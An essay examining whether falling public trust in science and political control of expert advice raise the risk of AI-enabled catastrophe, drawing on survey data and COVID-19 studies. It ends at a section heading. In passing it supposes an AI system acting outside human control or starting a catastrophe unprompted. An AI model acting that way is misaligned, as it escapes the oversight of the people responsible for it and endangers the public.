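# How loss of trust in science and political control of expert advice could raise the risk of AI-enabled catastrophe

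## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers who study catastrophic risk argue that a society copes worse with powerful artificial intelligence when its scientific institutions are weak, when politicians control what those institutions report, or when much of the public does not believe them. Under these conditions, they argue, a government is less likely to learn of a danger early enough to stop it, and people are less likely to act together if the government fails to do so. They do not claim that distrust alone causes such disasters.

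People worried about loss of trust in science and political control of expert advice long before AI. AI raises more questions that very few people can answer for themselves, such as whether a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, whether an AI designed a virus that is spreading, or whether a video of the health minister is real. Almost everyone, including almost every minister, has to trust someone else's answer.

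### Hazards and amplifiers

An AI-enabled catastrophe is harm on a very large scale that AI makes possible. People might misuse a system, for example to design a pathogen, or a system might act outside human control. The hazard is the dangerous event or capability, such as the pathogen or the model that can design one. Most of the argument concerns a society's ability to prevent or respond to the event, which is separate from the hazard.

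A risk amplifier is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe without directly causing it. The best-known version of the idea is the "existential risk factor", from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through an unrecoverable collapse or tyranny. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) restates the definition of a risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can raise the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduce our ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most of humanity alive but still push the countries fighting it towards using nuclear or biological weapons, or towards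 inventing worse ones.

Ord borrowed the approach from public health. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease divide ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also estimate how much ill health would vanish if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not itself a disease. Ord did roughly the same for war. He put total existential risk at about one in six, and estimated that ending the chance of great-power war this century might remove as much as a tenth of that risk. This is one philosopher's estimate, not a measurement, but a full answer about science would take the same form. It would estimate how much the total risk would fall if the distrust and the political control went away.

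AI-enabled catastrophe is a wider category than Ord's. It would include a pandemic that someone started with AI's help and that killed fifty million people, even though humanity would survive and probably recover.

Some writers make a bolder claim than amplification. The cyber expert Herbert Lin, whose article GZERO Media describes in *The Fake News Atom Bomb*, holds that corrupted information amplifies the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change, and that information warfare has itself become an existential threat. Others describe a slow loss with no single moment of disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes accumulative from decisive risk and counts "epistemic insecurity", the erosion of shared ways to verify things, as part of the accumulative kind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that democratic government, science and markets all depend on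 shared ways of establishing facts and can become dysfunctional as those erode. The amplifier claim is more modest and easier to defend, because it does not require showing that confusion alone could bring down a civilisation.

Distrust can sometimes trigger a crisis as well as amplify one. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes how, in 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp that Metro Bank was unstable led customers to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. A pathogen differs from a bank run because it spreads whether or not anyone believes in it.

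### Trust and trustworthiness

Shared scientific institutions are the bodies and practices that people of different politics use to settle factual questions. They include agencies, academies, journals, statistical offices and advisory committees. A recent addition is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks (official names vary).

Trust is the willingness to rely on a source, and trustworthiness is whether the source deserves it. Much writing on the subject confuses the two, which makes every fall in trust look like a loss. If an agency has sound evidence that a new model is dangerous and half the country ignores its warning, that is a failure of trust. But if a minister makes the agency drop the warning and the public still believes the agency, people are worse off for their trust, and anyone who had stopped listening would have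 been right to do so.

The minister in that example is engaged in political interference with scientific advice, which means changing, suppressing or pre-selecting what experts report for political reasons. A government that hears the experts out and then decides against their advice is not interfering in this sense, because advisers who know about infection rates or model capabilities have no special authority over how much liberty or money to give up for safety.

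Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 70% of each of two equally large parties trust scientists, and ten years later the figures are 90% and 50%. The average is still 70%, but the parties are now 40 points apart. This is polarisation of trust, and it could matter more than the average when a response needs nearly everyone to take part.

The broadest of these terms is epistemic security. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. Elizabeth Seger, the report's lead author, later described it in *Exploring epistemic security* (2022) as "keeping knowledge safe", much as national security is about keeping countries safe. She writes that good information has never been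 so easy to produce and send, but that the people receiving it have trouble assessing it. When they are short of time, they judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it, and a network of automated accounts can fake that support.

Once fakes are common, they also let dishonest people dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. According to Seger, claims that a video was faked helped to justify a coup attempt in Gabon, and similar claims helped to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister.

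### The five premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Preventing or surviving an AI-enabled catastrophe takes collective action, and the action has to rest on facts that most people cannot check.
2. Such action needs institutions that can find those facts and that people believe.
3. The institutions, or people's belief in them, are weakening.
4. The weakening harms prevention and response more than it reduces the hazard.
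5. Other safeguards do not make up the loss.

If all five hold, the decline of scientific institutions raises the risk of catastrophe. But each is open to dispute, and some are much more secure than others.

A pandemic is the clearest case in which survival takes collective action. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that an adequate response to COVID-19 required political bodies able to deal with the threat and a public willing to quarantine, wear masks and get vaccinated. The need for collective action is less clear for hazards that a few people can stop. A company that finds its new model dangerous and withholds it needs its staff to be right and its managers to listen to them, but it does not need the public to believe them.

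The premise about institutions covers both their technical capacity and people's trust in them, and an agency can lose one without the other. An agency that loses its laboratories may still be trusted for years, while one that keeps them all may find that people ignore its advice. Money can rebuild laboratories, but it is much less clear what would restore trust.

Surveys can show whether public belief in the institutions is weakening, and budgets and staffing records can show whether their capacity is. But the argument can be made without assuming that either is happening. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), argues that a society needs a certain level of epistemic security to prepare for the crises it faces, and that this threshold rises as crises become more demanding. Her case does not depend on things being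 especially dire now or on expecting them to get much worse. Institutions that were good enough for seasonal influenza might not be good enough for an engineered virus, even if they had not weakened at all. Surveys showing steady trust could not refute this version of the argument, but it is harder to test because nobody has a measure of the threshold.

The fourth premise compares the harm distrust does with the good it might do, for instance by making a country slower to adopt a dangerous technology. The premise is true only if the harm is greater, so evidence of harm alone is not enough to establish it.

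A country with a broken health agency may still have other safeguards, such as courts, insurers, universities, a competent army medical corps, neighbours whose agencies work, and the safety staff at AI companies. If these can make up for the agency's failure, the conclusion fails even if every earlier step in the argument is true. They probably cannot if they all rely on the same public data and trained people.

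### Two routes and a formula

Weak or disbelieved institutions could lead to disaster by two routes, and different people have to do the believing in each.

One route to catastrophe is a failure to govern AI. Over months or years, legislators and regulators have to learn what the systems can do, agree that some of it is dangerous, and make rules. Only a few hundred people may be directly involved, and most citizens will never read the evidence, so public distrust affects the process mainly through politics. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how voters might polarise and their representatives become unwilling to compromise, making it harder to pass laws on pressing problems. Political control of advice can do damage faster, since it may take only one official to bury a test result. Seger adds that crisis management includes scanning for risks before they mature, and that a chaotic information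 environment makes emerging threats harder to spot. An adversary could even create that chaos deliberately as a smokescreen.

The other route is a failure to respond to an emergency, when millions of people have to act within days on advice they cannot verify. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) explains that when damage causes further damage, as in an epidemic, early action can be far more effective than the same action later. Anything that impedes cooperation gives the damage time to grow, and the paper lists decreased trust among the things that make cooperation harder.

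A country could do well on one route and badly on the other. For example, its expert civil servants might write excellent AI rules even though few people there would obey a quarantine order.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also supply the arithmetic. They picture three layers of defence against human extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild even then. The probability that a given risk ends in extinction is the product of three chances, p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. Catastrophes short of extinction do not need the last term. It helps, on the other hand, to separate the hazard from the chance that prevention fails, which gives:

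risk = hazard × chance prevention fails × chance response fails

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 1% chance that someone tries to cause a catastrophe with AI or that an AI system starts to cause one unprompted. Suppose also that prevention fails in 20% of these cases, and that response fails in 25% of the cases that prevention misses. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 1% × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05%. If institutions decline and both failure rates rise by half, to 30% and 37.5%, the yearly risk more than doubles, to 1% × 0.30 × 0.375 = 0.1125%.

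| | Chance prevention fails | Chance response fails | Yearly risk | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Prevention worsens by half | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.075% | 1.5 times |
| Both worsen by half | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.1125% | 2.25 times |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. They show how the effects multiply when an amplifier weakens both defences, since a factor of 1.5 for each gives a combined factor of 2.25. The hazard stays at 1% throughout. If the same distrust also reduced the hazard enough, the overall risk would fall instead of rising.

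Distrust can also add only a little risk when the response to a hazard would probably fail anyway. If the response fails nine times in ten even when people trust the authorities, distrust can at most raise that to ten in ten, which is far less than a 50% increase. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a related point about reducing risk. They note that when a failure chance is already close to 100%, it can be very hard to bring down, so money spent there may do little. The emergency route therefore matters most for dangers that a well-organised society could contain, such as an outbreak. If an AI system did its damage within minutes, public trust would make little difference, and nearly everything would depend on prevention.

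Multiplying the factors is valid if each is conditional on the one before, so that the second chance describes how well response works after prevention has failed. People seldom know that chance and instead have a general impression of how well a country handles emergencies. That impression can differ from the chance needed here, because the same weakness may cause both prevention and response to fail.

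Another invented example shows how much this might matter. Imagine two kinds of country, equally common and equally exposed to the 1% hazard. In the well-run kind, prevention and response each fail 10% of the time. In the badly run kind, prevention fails 30% of the time and response 40%. The average failure rates are still 20% and 25%, so multiplying them by the hazard again gives 0.05%. The true average is 0.065%, nearly a third higher, because the emergencies that get past prevention happen mostly in the badly run countries, which are also worse at responding to them.

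Dependence can also lower the risk. A narrow escape might frighten people into taking the next warning seriously, so that a failure of prevention improves the response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they leave such interactions out of their analysis, but they give the example of traffic restrictions in a pandemic, which could slow research on a treatment but could also incidentally hinder a malicious group. The formula is useful for keeping track of what somebody is claiming, but the sources for this argument do not give the numbers to put into it.

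### From the 2020 report to the Doomsday Clock

The report on epistemic security came out in October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers worked with three British bodies: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In their workshops, participants worked through invented but plausible crises to identify what would stop a democracy from making an informed decision in time.

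Seger and colleagues identified four kinds of threat. Adversaries can interfere with a society's decisions more easily than they once could, and so can "blunderers", who do it by accident. Information is so abundant that attention is scarce, and sources compete for it at the expense of truth. Insular communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges their views. New technology also makes it harder to judge whether a particular source deserves trust. All four concern how information travels and how people receive it. Political control of expert advice, such as a minister rewriting an agency's findings before anyone sees them, is a rather different problem and becomes prominent only in later versions of the argument.

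Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen added AI itself to the list of causes. They argued that recommendation algorithms and deepfakes already damage a society's ability to make collective decisions, and so could increase the risk from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change even if no machine reaches human-level intelligence. If they are right, AI affects the formula in two ways, by raising the hazard and by weakening the defences. They offered this as a hypothesis and mostly left out the benefits of AI, so their paper identifies possible causes but does not estimate a net effect.

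Seger, by then at the British think tank Demos, returned to the scenario method in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026). In September 2025, Demos and a security centre at the Turing Institute gathered 30 experts to work through four invented crises. One began with a chemical attack by far-right extremists. People then used deepfakes to blame a minority community, which set off revenge attacks and undermined trust in the authorities. Another was a bank run, in which hostile states wore down confidence until official reassurances sounded like a cover-up.

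Exercises like these are good at finding weaknesses in a system. They provide very little evidence of how often those weaknesses cause failures, because the participants write the crisis themselves and know that it is supposed to go wrong. Seger reports that similar exercises anticipated the communication failures of COVID-19 and dynamics resembling the riots that followed a knife attack in Southport, England, in 2024. That would count in the method's favour, but a fair assessment would also have to count the scenarios that never came true.

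The argument also appears in the 2026 Doomsday Clock statement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded in 1945, sets the clock each year, with midnight standing for global catastrophe. In January 2026 it moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Much of the accompanying statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons and climate change. The statement also describes the rise of autocracy as an amplifier, though it doesn't use that word. It calls this rise "not in itself an existential threat" but a "threat accelerant" that makes other dangers harder to reverse.

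*The biosecurity outlook* (2026), the Bulletin's companion text on biological threats, contains the most important passage for the argument about science. Two of its four concerns fit the formula closely. AI tools that can help design new biological threats, or make older ones easier to obtain, raise the hazard. The "rapid dismantling and degradation" of American public health, which includes cuts to research, countermeasure stockpiles, disease surveillance and the public health workforce, weakens the defences. The Bulletin says an accelerating loss of trust in science, vaccines and health authorities has amplified the damage. A further text, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), addresses political control, complaining about limits on the release of health and climate data and bans on government scientists publishing in international journals.

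These texts show that a prominent group of experts now holds the full argument, covering both the hazard and the defences against it, but they are weaker evidence that the argument is true. The Clock's setting is a judgement rather than a measurement. It is made by the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, which consults a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Four seconds on the Clock do not correspond to any change in probability, and a different panel could have set the hands elsewhere without miscalculating. The Bulletin also writes as an advocate. It calls the American research cuts "ignorance-driven" and does not set out the administration's reasons for them. It does not try to separate the harm done by closing a surveillance programme from the harm done when people stop believing what such programmes report, although the two need different remedies.

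## How far public trust in science has fallen

Pollsters have asked the public about science for decades, so their results can partly test the Bulletin's claim that trust is falling ever faster. The results are also relevant to the third premise, that the institutions or people's belief in them are weakening. Different writers describe the results as a collapse, a decline or a polarisation. A collapse would mean that most people stopped relying on science at all, while a decline would mean that average trust fell but most people kept some. Polarisation between political groups could happen with or without a decline.

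### What pollsters ask

Pollsters ask about trust in science in different ways. Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, asks people whether they trust science "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", and asks separately about scientists. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks how much confidence people have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, has asked since 1973 about confidence in the people running the scientific community.

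Someone could reasonably answer each question differently. They might think that vaccines work, suspect that the researchers who recommend them are too close to drug companies, and have no opinion about who runs the scientific community. *Britain talks trust in science* (Herrick, Tryl and Henderson, 2026), a report by Wellcome and the think tank More in Common, found that 84% of Britons have at least some trust in science, but 36% believe that funders' interests ultimately shape what scientists study and conclude. Since those figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of Britons must hold both opinions.

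The result also depends on which answers count as trust. Only 34% of the same Britons trust science "a lot", so a journalist could truthfully report either that five in six trust science or that two in three lack strong trust in it.

In Wellcome's first Global Monitor, in 2018, 35% of British respondents had a high level of trust in scientists, Chemistry World reported. That figure comes from an index about scientists, which Labmate Online describes as built from five questions. The recent 34% comes from a single question about science, so the similar figures don't show that trust in Britain has stayed the same.

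Country rankings can differ even more between surveys. In 2025 Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues published a study of trust in scientists among 71,922 people in 68 countries. Egypt came first, followed by India, Nigeria and Kenya, according to R&D World's *Global survey finds widespread trust in science, calls for greater public engagement* (2025). But in Wellcome's latest survey, 21% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a lot of trust in science. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), which uses Wellcome's data, puts Spain first with 67.9%, compared with 5.8% in Togo. Nigeria and Kenya may be unusual for their region, but the results probably also differ because the researchers reached different people and asked different questions. Comparing one pollster's results over time is usually safer, as long as the question and method stay the same.

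### The world since 2018

The largest source of data on such trends is the Wellcome Global Monitor. Its latest edition (Wellcome, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 140,000 people in 140 countries, 108 of which took part in all three rounds, in 2018, 2020 and 2025. The table takes its global results from Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026), its figures for Brazil and Chile from Eurasia Review's complete copy of that article, and its figures for Germany from Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Umfrage in über 100 Ländern*.

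| | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 countries: at least some trust in science | 77% | 80% | 72% |
| 108 countries: little or no trust in science | 13% | 13% | 19% |
| 108 countries: "a lot" of trust in scientists | 34% | 43% | 32% |
| Brazil: at least some trust in science | 64% | 76% | 74% |
| Chile: at least some trust in science | – | 81% | 63% |
| Germany: "a lot" of trust in science | 54% | 67% | 60% |

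The size of the decline depends heavily on the starting year. Strong trust in scientists has dropped by a quarter since 2020 but by only two percentage points since 2018. The fairer baseline is 2018, because the 2020 interviews took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were looking to scientists for help.

Distrust was 13% in both 2018 and 2020, then grew by six points, or nearly half, by 2025. This growth is harder to dismiss as the end of a pandemic bump, because distrust had not dipped in 2020. The three points that trust gained that year must have come, on balance, from people who had previously expressed neither trust nor distrust.

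Three survey rounds cannot show whether the fall is accelerating. All of the loss since 2020 might have happened by 2022 or in the last year.

The averages also combine places where trust moved in opposite directions. Süddeutsche Zeitung reports that only Western and Southern Europe had higher trust in 2025 than in 2018. In sub-Saharan Africa, trust fell in both intervals. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has suffered years of war and repeated Ebola outbreaks, 22% of people had no trust in science at all. Trust in Brazil ended ten points above its 2018 level, while trust in Chile fell 18 points in five years.

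Trust in science differs more between rich and poor people than it used to. Among people who said they were living comfortably, 39% trusted science "a lot", compared with 20% of those who were struggling. HealthStat.gr's *Γιατί η επιστήμη αντιμετωπίζει κρίση εμπιστοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the findings, reports that this 19-point gap was 13 points in 2018. Jason Gale's Bloomberg article *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* reports that strong trust has fallen since 2020 by 16 points among struggling people and 10 among comfortable ones. That six-point difference accounts for the whole increase since 2018, so the gap seems to have held steady into the first year of the pandemic and widened afterwards. Trust also fell substantially among comfortable people, so poverty cannot fully explain the decline.

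The Cologna study measured trust only once, so it cannot show a trend. The average score was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is above the midpoint but well short of full trust. R&D World reports that 78% of respondents thought scientists were qualified, but only 57% thought they were honest and 56% thought they cared about people's wellbeing. People evidently doubt scientists' honesty and concern for others more than their ability. Someone deciding whether to act on a warning about a dangerous AI model or a new virus needs to believe that the people giving it are honest as well as qualified.

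Mark Henderson of Wellcome, presenting the Monitor in Berlin, said there was no crisis or "wholesale collapse", though he saw underlying fragility. In *The surprising truth about trust in science*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, sees "a rhetoric of science in crisis" rather than an actual crisis. She traces that rhetoric to the 2010s, when scientists and journalists realised that many results in biomedicine and psychology could not be reproduced.

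### How American trust can be both high and divided

The United States has gone against the global trend. Salisbury's newsletter about the Monitor, *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*, reports that 52% of Americans trust science "a lot", compared with 26% of people worldwide. The share of Americans who think science benefits most people in their country rose from 48% in 2018 to 57%, while the global figure fell.

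Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, report that 87% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020. That share fell to 73% in 2023, then rose to 77% by October 2025, when Pew Research Center (2026) began surveying 5,111 adults. In that survey, 28% had a great deal of confidence, down from about four in ten in early 2020.

These results can all be true. Wellcome's 52% looks high compared with other countries, while Pew's 77% is down from the first weeks of the pandemic. The two organisations also ask about different things, and many Americans may think highly of science but doubt scientists' motives.

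Confidence in scientists also differs widely by party. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 90% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 65% of Republicans.

The gap has almost certainly grown since April 2020. The average was 87% then, so if the two parties were equal in size, a 25-point gap would have required an implausible 99.5% of Democrats to be confident. Republicans must also account for most of the ten-point fall since then. Democrats are still at 90%, so they could explain at most half of it even if all of them had been confident in 2020.

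Wellcome's interviews also suggest a political divide. Among Americans who disapproved of their country's leader, 74% said science benefits people like them "a lot", against 44% of those who approved. Gale notes that the interviews took place after Donald Trump won the 2024 election but while Joe Biden was still president, and Süddeutsche Zeitung points out that this makes it unclear which man respondents had in mind. They probably meant Trump, since otherwise Biden's supporters would have been the more sceptical group, which is very hard to reconcile with Pew's results.

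In either case, the interviews took place too early to capture any reaction to Trump's second administration. Pew's later survey could have captured a reaction, but confidence was 77%, compared with 76% a year earlier, and Kennedy and Kikuchi found that the views of both parties were largely unchanged. Confidence in particular health agencies may have changed differently.

Americans' views of science also differ by religion and education. Salisbury cites an analysis by the news site STAT of Wellcome's data on who thinks science benefits most people in their country. Religious and non-religious people were 5 points apart on average in rich countries but 24 points apart in the United States, as were Americans with and without college degrees. White adults used to have more confidence in scientists than Black adults, but Pew Research Center has found similar levels in recent years.

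Trust also depends on which scientists people have in mind. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) found Republicans more sceptical than Democrats of academic science, but 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had confidence in research by private industry. King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026) found a wider political divide in trust for climate researchers than for scientists in any other field. A scientist whose findings seem to call for regulation may therefore meet more partisan distrust than one who works for a company, and it is unclear which of the two most scientists who warn about AI resemble.

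The longer record makes a sudden collapse even less plausible. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes high overall confidence among Americans across the half century that the General Social Survey covers, followed by a recent fall. It focuses mainly on how trust in science has become part of political identity. *Political polarization of trust in science (2026)*, in Public Understanding of Science, argues that the changes of the pandemic years are part of a long-term trend of both sides moving apart. Pew's figures since 2020 support only half of this, because Republican confidence has fallen while Democratic confidence was already so high that it had little room to rise. Any movement by both sides would have to appear in data from a longer period.

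### The British drop

In the British report, Herrick and colleagues write that 34% of Britons now trust science "a lot", down from 63% in 2020. If that is right, the share with strong trust has fallen by nearly half in about five years.

The comparison is weak, however. The 63% comes from the 2020 Global Monitor, for which interviewers phoned 1,000 people on landlines in October and November 2020, according to a footnote by Herrick and colleagues. The 34% comes from More in Common's own research five years later, which used a different method. People tend to give more positive answers to a live interviewer than on a form. Landline users are also older than average, and older people trust scientists more, according to one of Cologna's co-authors. The 2020 figure may be too high for both reasons, and trust also peaked worldwide that year.

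Germany's figures are a rough check on Britain's 29-point drop. In Wellcome's surveys, strong trust in Germany fell from 67% to 60% between 2020 and 2025. Trust could have fallen four times as much in Britain, but a change of method more likely explains a good part of the drop there.

Even so, trust has probably fallen somewhat in Britain. Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* describes an Ipsos poll for the government's research funding body, in which 69% of people trusted scientists who work for the government to follow rules and regulations, down from 78%. The figure for university researchers was 87%. A nine-point fall is much smaller than one of 29 points, but it concerns the people who would issue an official warning in an emergency.

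### Why trust fell

None of these surveys establishes a cause. Wellcome's Philippa Michael told SciDev.Net that the Monitor shows where trust has fallen but not why. Wellcome does not expect to publish its interview research on the reasons until autumn 2027. For now, explanations have to be judged by how well they fit the pattern of decline.

The fall in trust in science may be part of a wider loss of trust in institutions of every kind. IFLScience's *Americans divided over belief that US science is losing ground* reports that between 2020 and 2023 Americans' confidence fell in all eight groups that Pew asks about, including the military, journalists and religious leaders, but has since held steady or risen. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* reports that trust in companies, governments, charities and the United Nations fell between 2024 and 2025, as did trust in science. In Britain, Henderson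 dates the loss of faith in institutions to the financial crisis of 2008.

This explains much of the decline, but scientists also lost more trust than others. According to HealthStat.gr, trust in them has fallen 11 points since 2020, the largest fall for any group in the Monitor. It had risen nine points during the pandemic, though, so most of the fall reversed an unusual gain. People still trust scientists more than governments, which 26% trust a lot, and journalists, whom 17% trust a lot. If trust is falling everywhere, a country cannot expect people who stop believing scientists to believe ministers or reporters instead.

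Voters changing parties could widen the gap in trust between parties without anyone changing their mind about science. For example, two parties might each have 100 voters, 70 of whom trust scientists. If 20 trusting voters leave the first party for the second and 20 distrustful voters go the other way, trust falls to 50% in the first party and rises to 90% in the second. The same 140 people still trust scientists.

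Switching of this kind has probably happened in the United States as education has become more closely tied to party. But it cannot explain why Pew's national average fell by ten points, because people who change parties without changing their opinions don't affect that average. To find out how much of the gap between the parties comes from switching, researchers would have to follow the same people for years. Switching alone would leave as many people willing to follow scientific advice as before, but it could still affect AI policy, because one party's politicians would have fewer voters who want them to listen to scientists.

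Politicians may also influence how much voters trust science. Eleonora Alabrese, an economist who worked on the Cologna study, says that conservatives trust science less in North America and parts of Europe but not worldwide, and suggests that political leaders may be influencing attitudes. This regional pattern is the best evidence for that influence, because distrust should be much more widespread among conservatives if their values caused it by themselves. Wellcome's chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, says that vaccines and masks became politically contested and that this probably reduced trust in science somewhat.

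But sceptical voters may have reasons for distrust beyond what politicians tell them. Herrick and colleagues found that about three in ten Britons think science has become too closely associated with political causes. Of the scientists they surveyed, 65% belonged to the two most left-leaning and socially liberal of the seven groups into which More in Common divides the public. A conservative who suspects that scientists have different values from her own is therefore often correct, and she may reasonably want to know whether those values have affected the advice, though the difference does not make the scientists' findings wrong. Henderson writes that there is nothing inherently wrong with the imbalance but that scientists must consciously reach beyond their own worldview.

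The decline in trust coincided with the pandemic, at least in the United States. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that confidence in scientists fell during the first two years of COVID-19 and is now about where it was in December 2021. Most of the American decline therefore came before chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022 and before Trump's second administration.

Henderson's account of Britain offers some possible reasons. Trust surged at first, then fell as the advice changed and politicians communicated uncertainty badly. Some people felt that scientists were too sure of themselves or gave too little weight to personal freedom, children's wellbeing and people's livelihoods. These complaints concern how scientists and politicians behaved, so some of the loss of trust may have been reasonable.

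Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation told SciDev.Net that the pandemic did not change the trajectory of trust in science in Africa. Parts of the continent never had the surge of trust that other places gained and then lost. She blames shortages, such as too few doses of the tuberculosis vaccine and unequal access to COVID-19 vaccines, which she says lead people to conclude that science is not meant for them. An African health ministry with this problem would need more vaccines, and explaining the science better would probably do little good.

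Hardship may explain many of the differences in trust between people and between countries. Gale reports lower trust in countries with more inequality, more perceived corruption or less confidence in public institutions. Among people with a lot of confidence in their country's hospitals and clinics, 43% trust science a lot, compared with 26% of people overall. Røttingen thinks struggling people may see science as part of a broader system that is not working for them.

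But these are correlations, and a generally gloomy person may rate her finances, her hospital and science poorly. There are also exceptions. Süddeutsche Zeitung reports that the recent losses of trust were largest among both the least and the most educated, and few of the most educated are likely to be poor. The United States is a rich country with very high inequality, but its level of strong trust is twice the world average.

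The explanations are compatible, but none is complete. The general loss of faith in institutions and the pandemic are the most likely reasons that average trust fell. Party switching and politicians' cues could explain much of the partisan gap in the United States, while hardship and poor services seem to best explain who trusts science least.

### Collapse, decline or polarisation

Trust in science has not collapsed, even in the groups that trust it least. In the most sceptical of More in Common's seven British groups, whose members spend much of their time online and have lost faith in traditional institutions, only 30% trust science little or not at all.

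Worldwide, trust in science has fallen five points since 2018, with large differences between regions. There is less evidence that the decline is accelerating. Americans' confidence has been roughly stable since the end of 2021, apart from a dip in 2023 that has since reversed.

"Polarisation" best describes trust in science in the United States, where the 25-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is more striking than the change in average trust. The term also applies to some European countries, but much less to the rest of the world.

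The third premise's claim about public belief is therefore true in a fairly weak form. Small distrustful groups could matter more to an argument about catastrophe than the average level of trust. Coringrato and colleagues at RAND Europe found moderate to high trust in Europe, the United States and Canada in a review summarised in OncoDaily's *What Makes Science Trustworthy*. They also warned that small pockets of distrust can do disproportionate damage by spreading misinformation and weakening support for policies. Alabrese similarly says in the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science* that even a small decline in trust among a minority could affect how policymakers use evidence.

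Trust in science is also only a rough guide to how people would respond to warnings about AI. In the 2023 report by the Survey Center on American Life, Democrats were much more worried than Republicans about climate change and nuclear war, but the two parties were about equally worried about AI turning against humanity (26% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans).

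## What trust changes in an emergency

Epidemics are better evidence of how people respond to warnings than opinion surveys are, because they show what people did as well as what they said. COVID-19 is especially useful because the same virus reached almost every country within months, and those countries differed greatly in how much people trusted scientists, the government and each other. If trust matters as much as the argument implies, more trusting countries should have had fewer infections, and more trusting people should have taken more precautions.

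### Trust and infections in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated how many infections each country had, then adjusted for things governments could not readily change, such as altitude, the seasons and national income. They then compared the adjusted infection rates with 28 measures of health systems, government and society, one measure at a time.

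Countries with more trust in government had fewer infections, and so did countries where more people said that most people can be trusted. If trust itself caused these differences, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by an estimated 12.9% (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%). On the same assumption, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections by an estimated 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%), or roughly 175 of the about 433 infections per 1,000 people in this period.

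Trust in science had no statistically significant link with infections, which counts against the view that it is the main thing protecting a country. The result is not conclusive, because the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They used the share of people who trusted science "a lot" in Wellcome's 2018 survey, two years before the pandemic, and set a strict threshold for significance because they were testing so many measures. Even so, there are clear counterexamples to that view. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance* notes that Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had unusually low trust in science for democracies and some of the best outcomes in the world, perhaps because earlier epidemics had given their institutions practice.

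Technical capacity did no better as a predictor. Before the pandemic, experts had scored countries on capacities such as laboratories and disease surveillance. Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between these scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low but kept both rates low. These findings seem to be better evidence that institutions need public belief than that they need capacity. However, the scores' designers never meant them to predict outcomes, and a good laboratory might matter much more against a disease that is harder to identify.

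The 40% figure is probably too high an estimate of what trust alone would achieve. Countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more corruption and inequality, either of which could spread disease in other ways, for example by forcing people to work while ill. The researchers tested each measure separately, so the two percentages overlap and cannot be added together. Even with both kinds of trust included, about 60% of the variation between countries remained unexplained. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also found lower mortality in parts of the country where people trusted each other more, but inequality could help to explain that too.

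A government can also replace some trust with force. By the same estimates, China had about one infection per 1,000 people by September 2021, after imposing some of the world's strictest controls. People there still had to act together, but this depended less on persuading each person.

### Who took precautions

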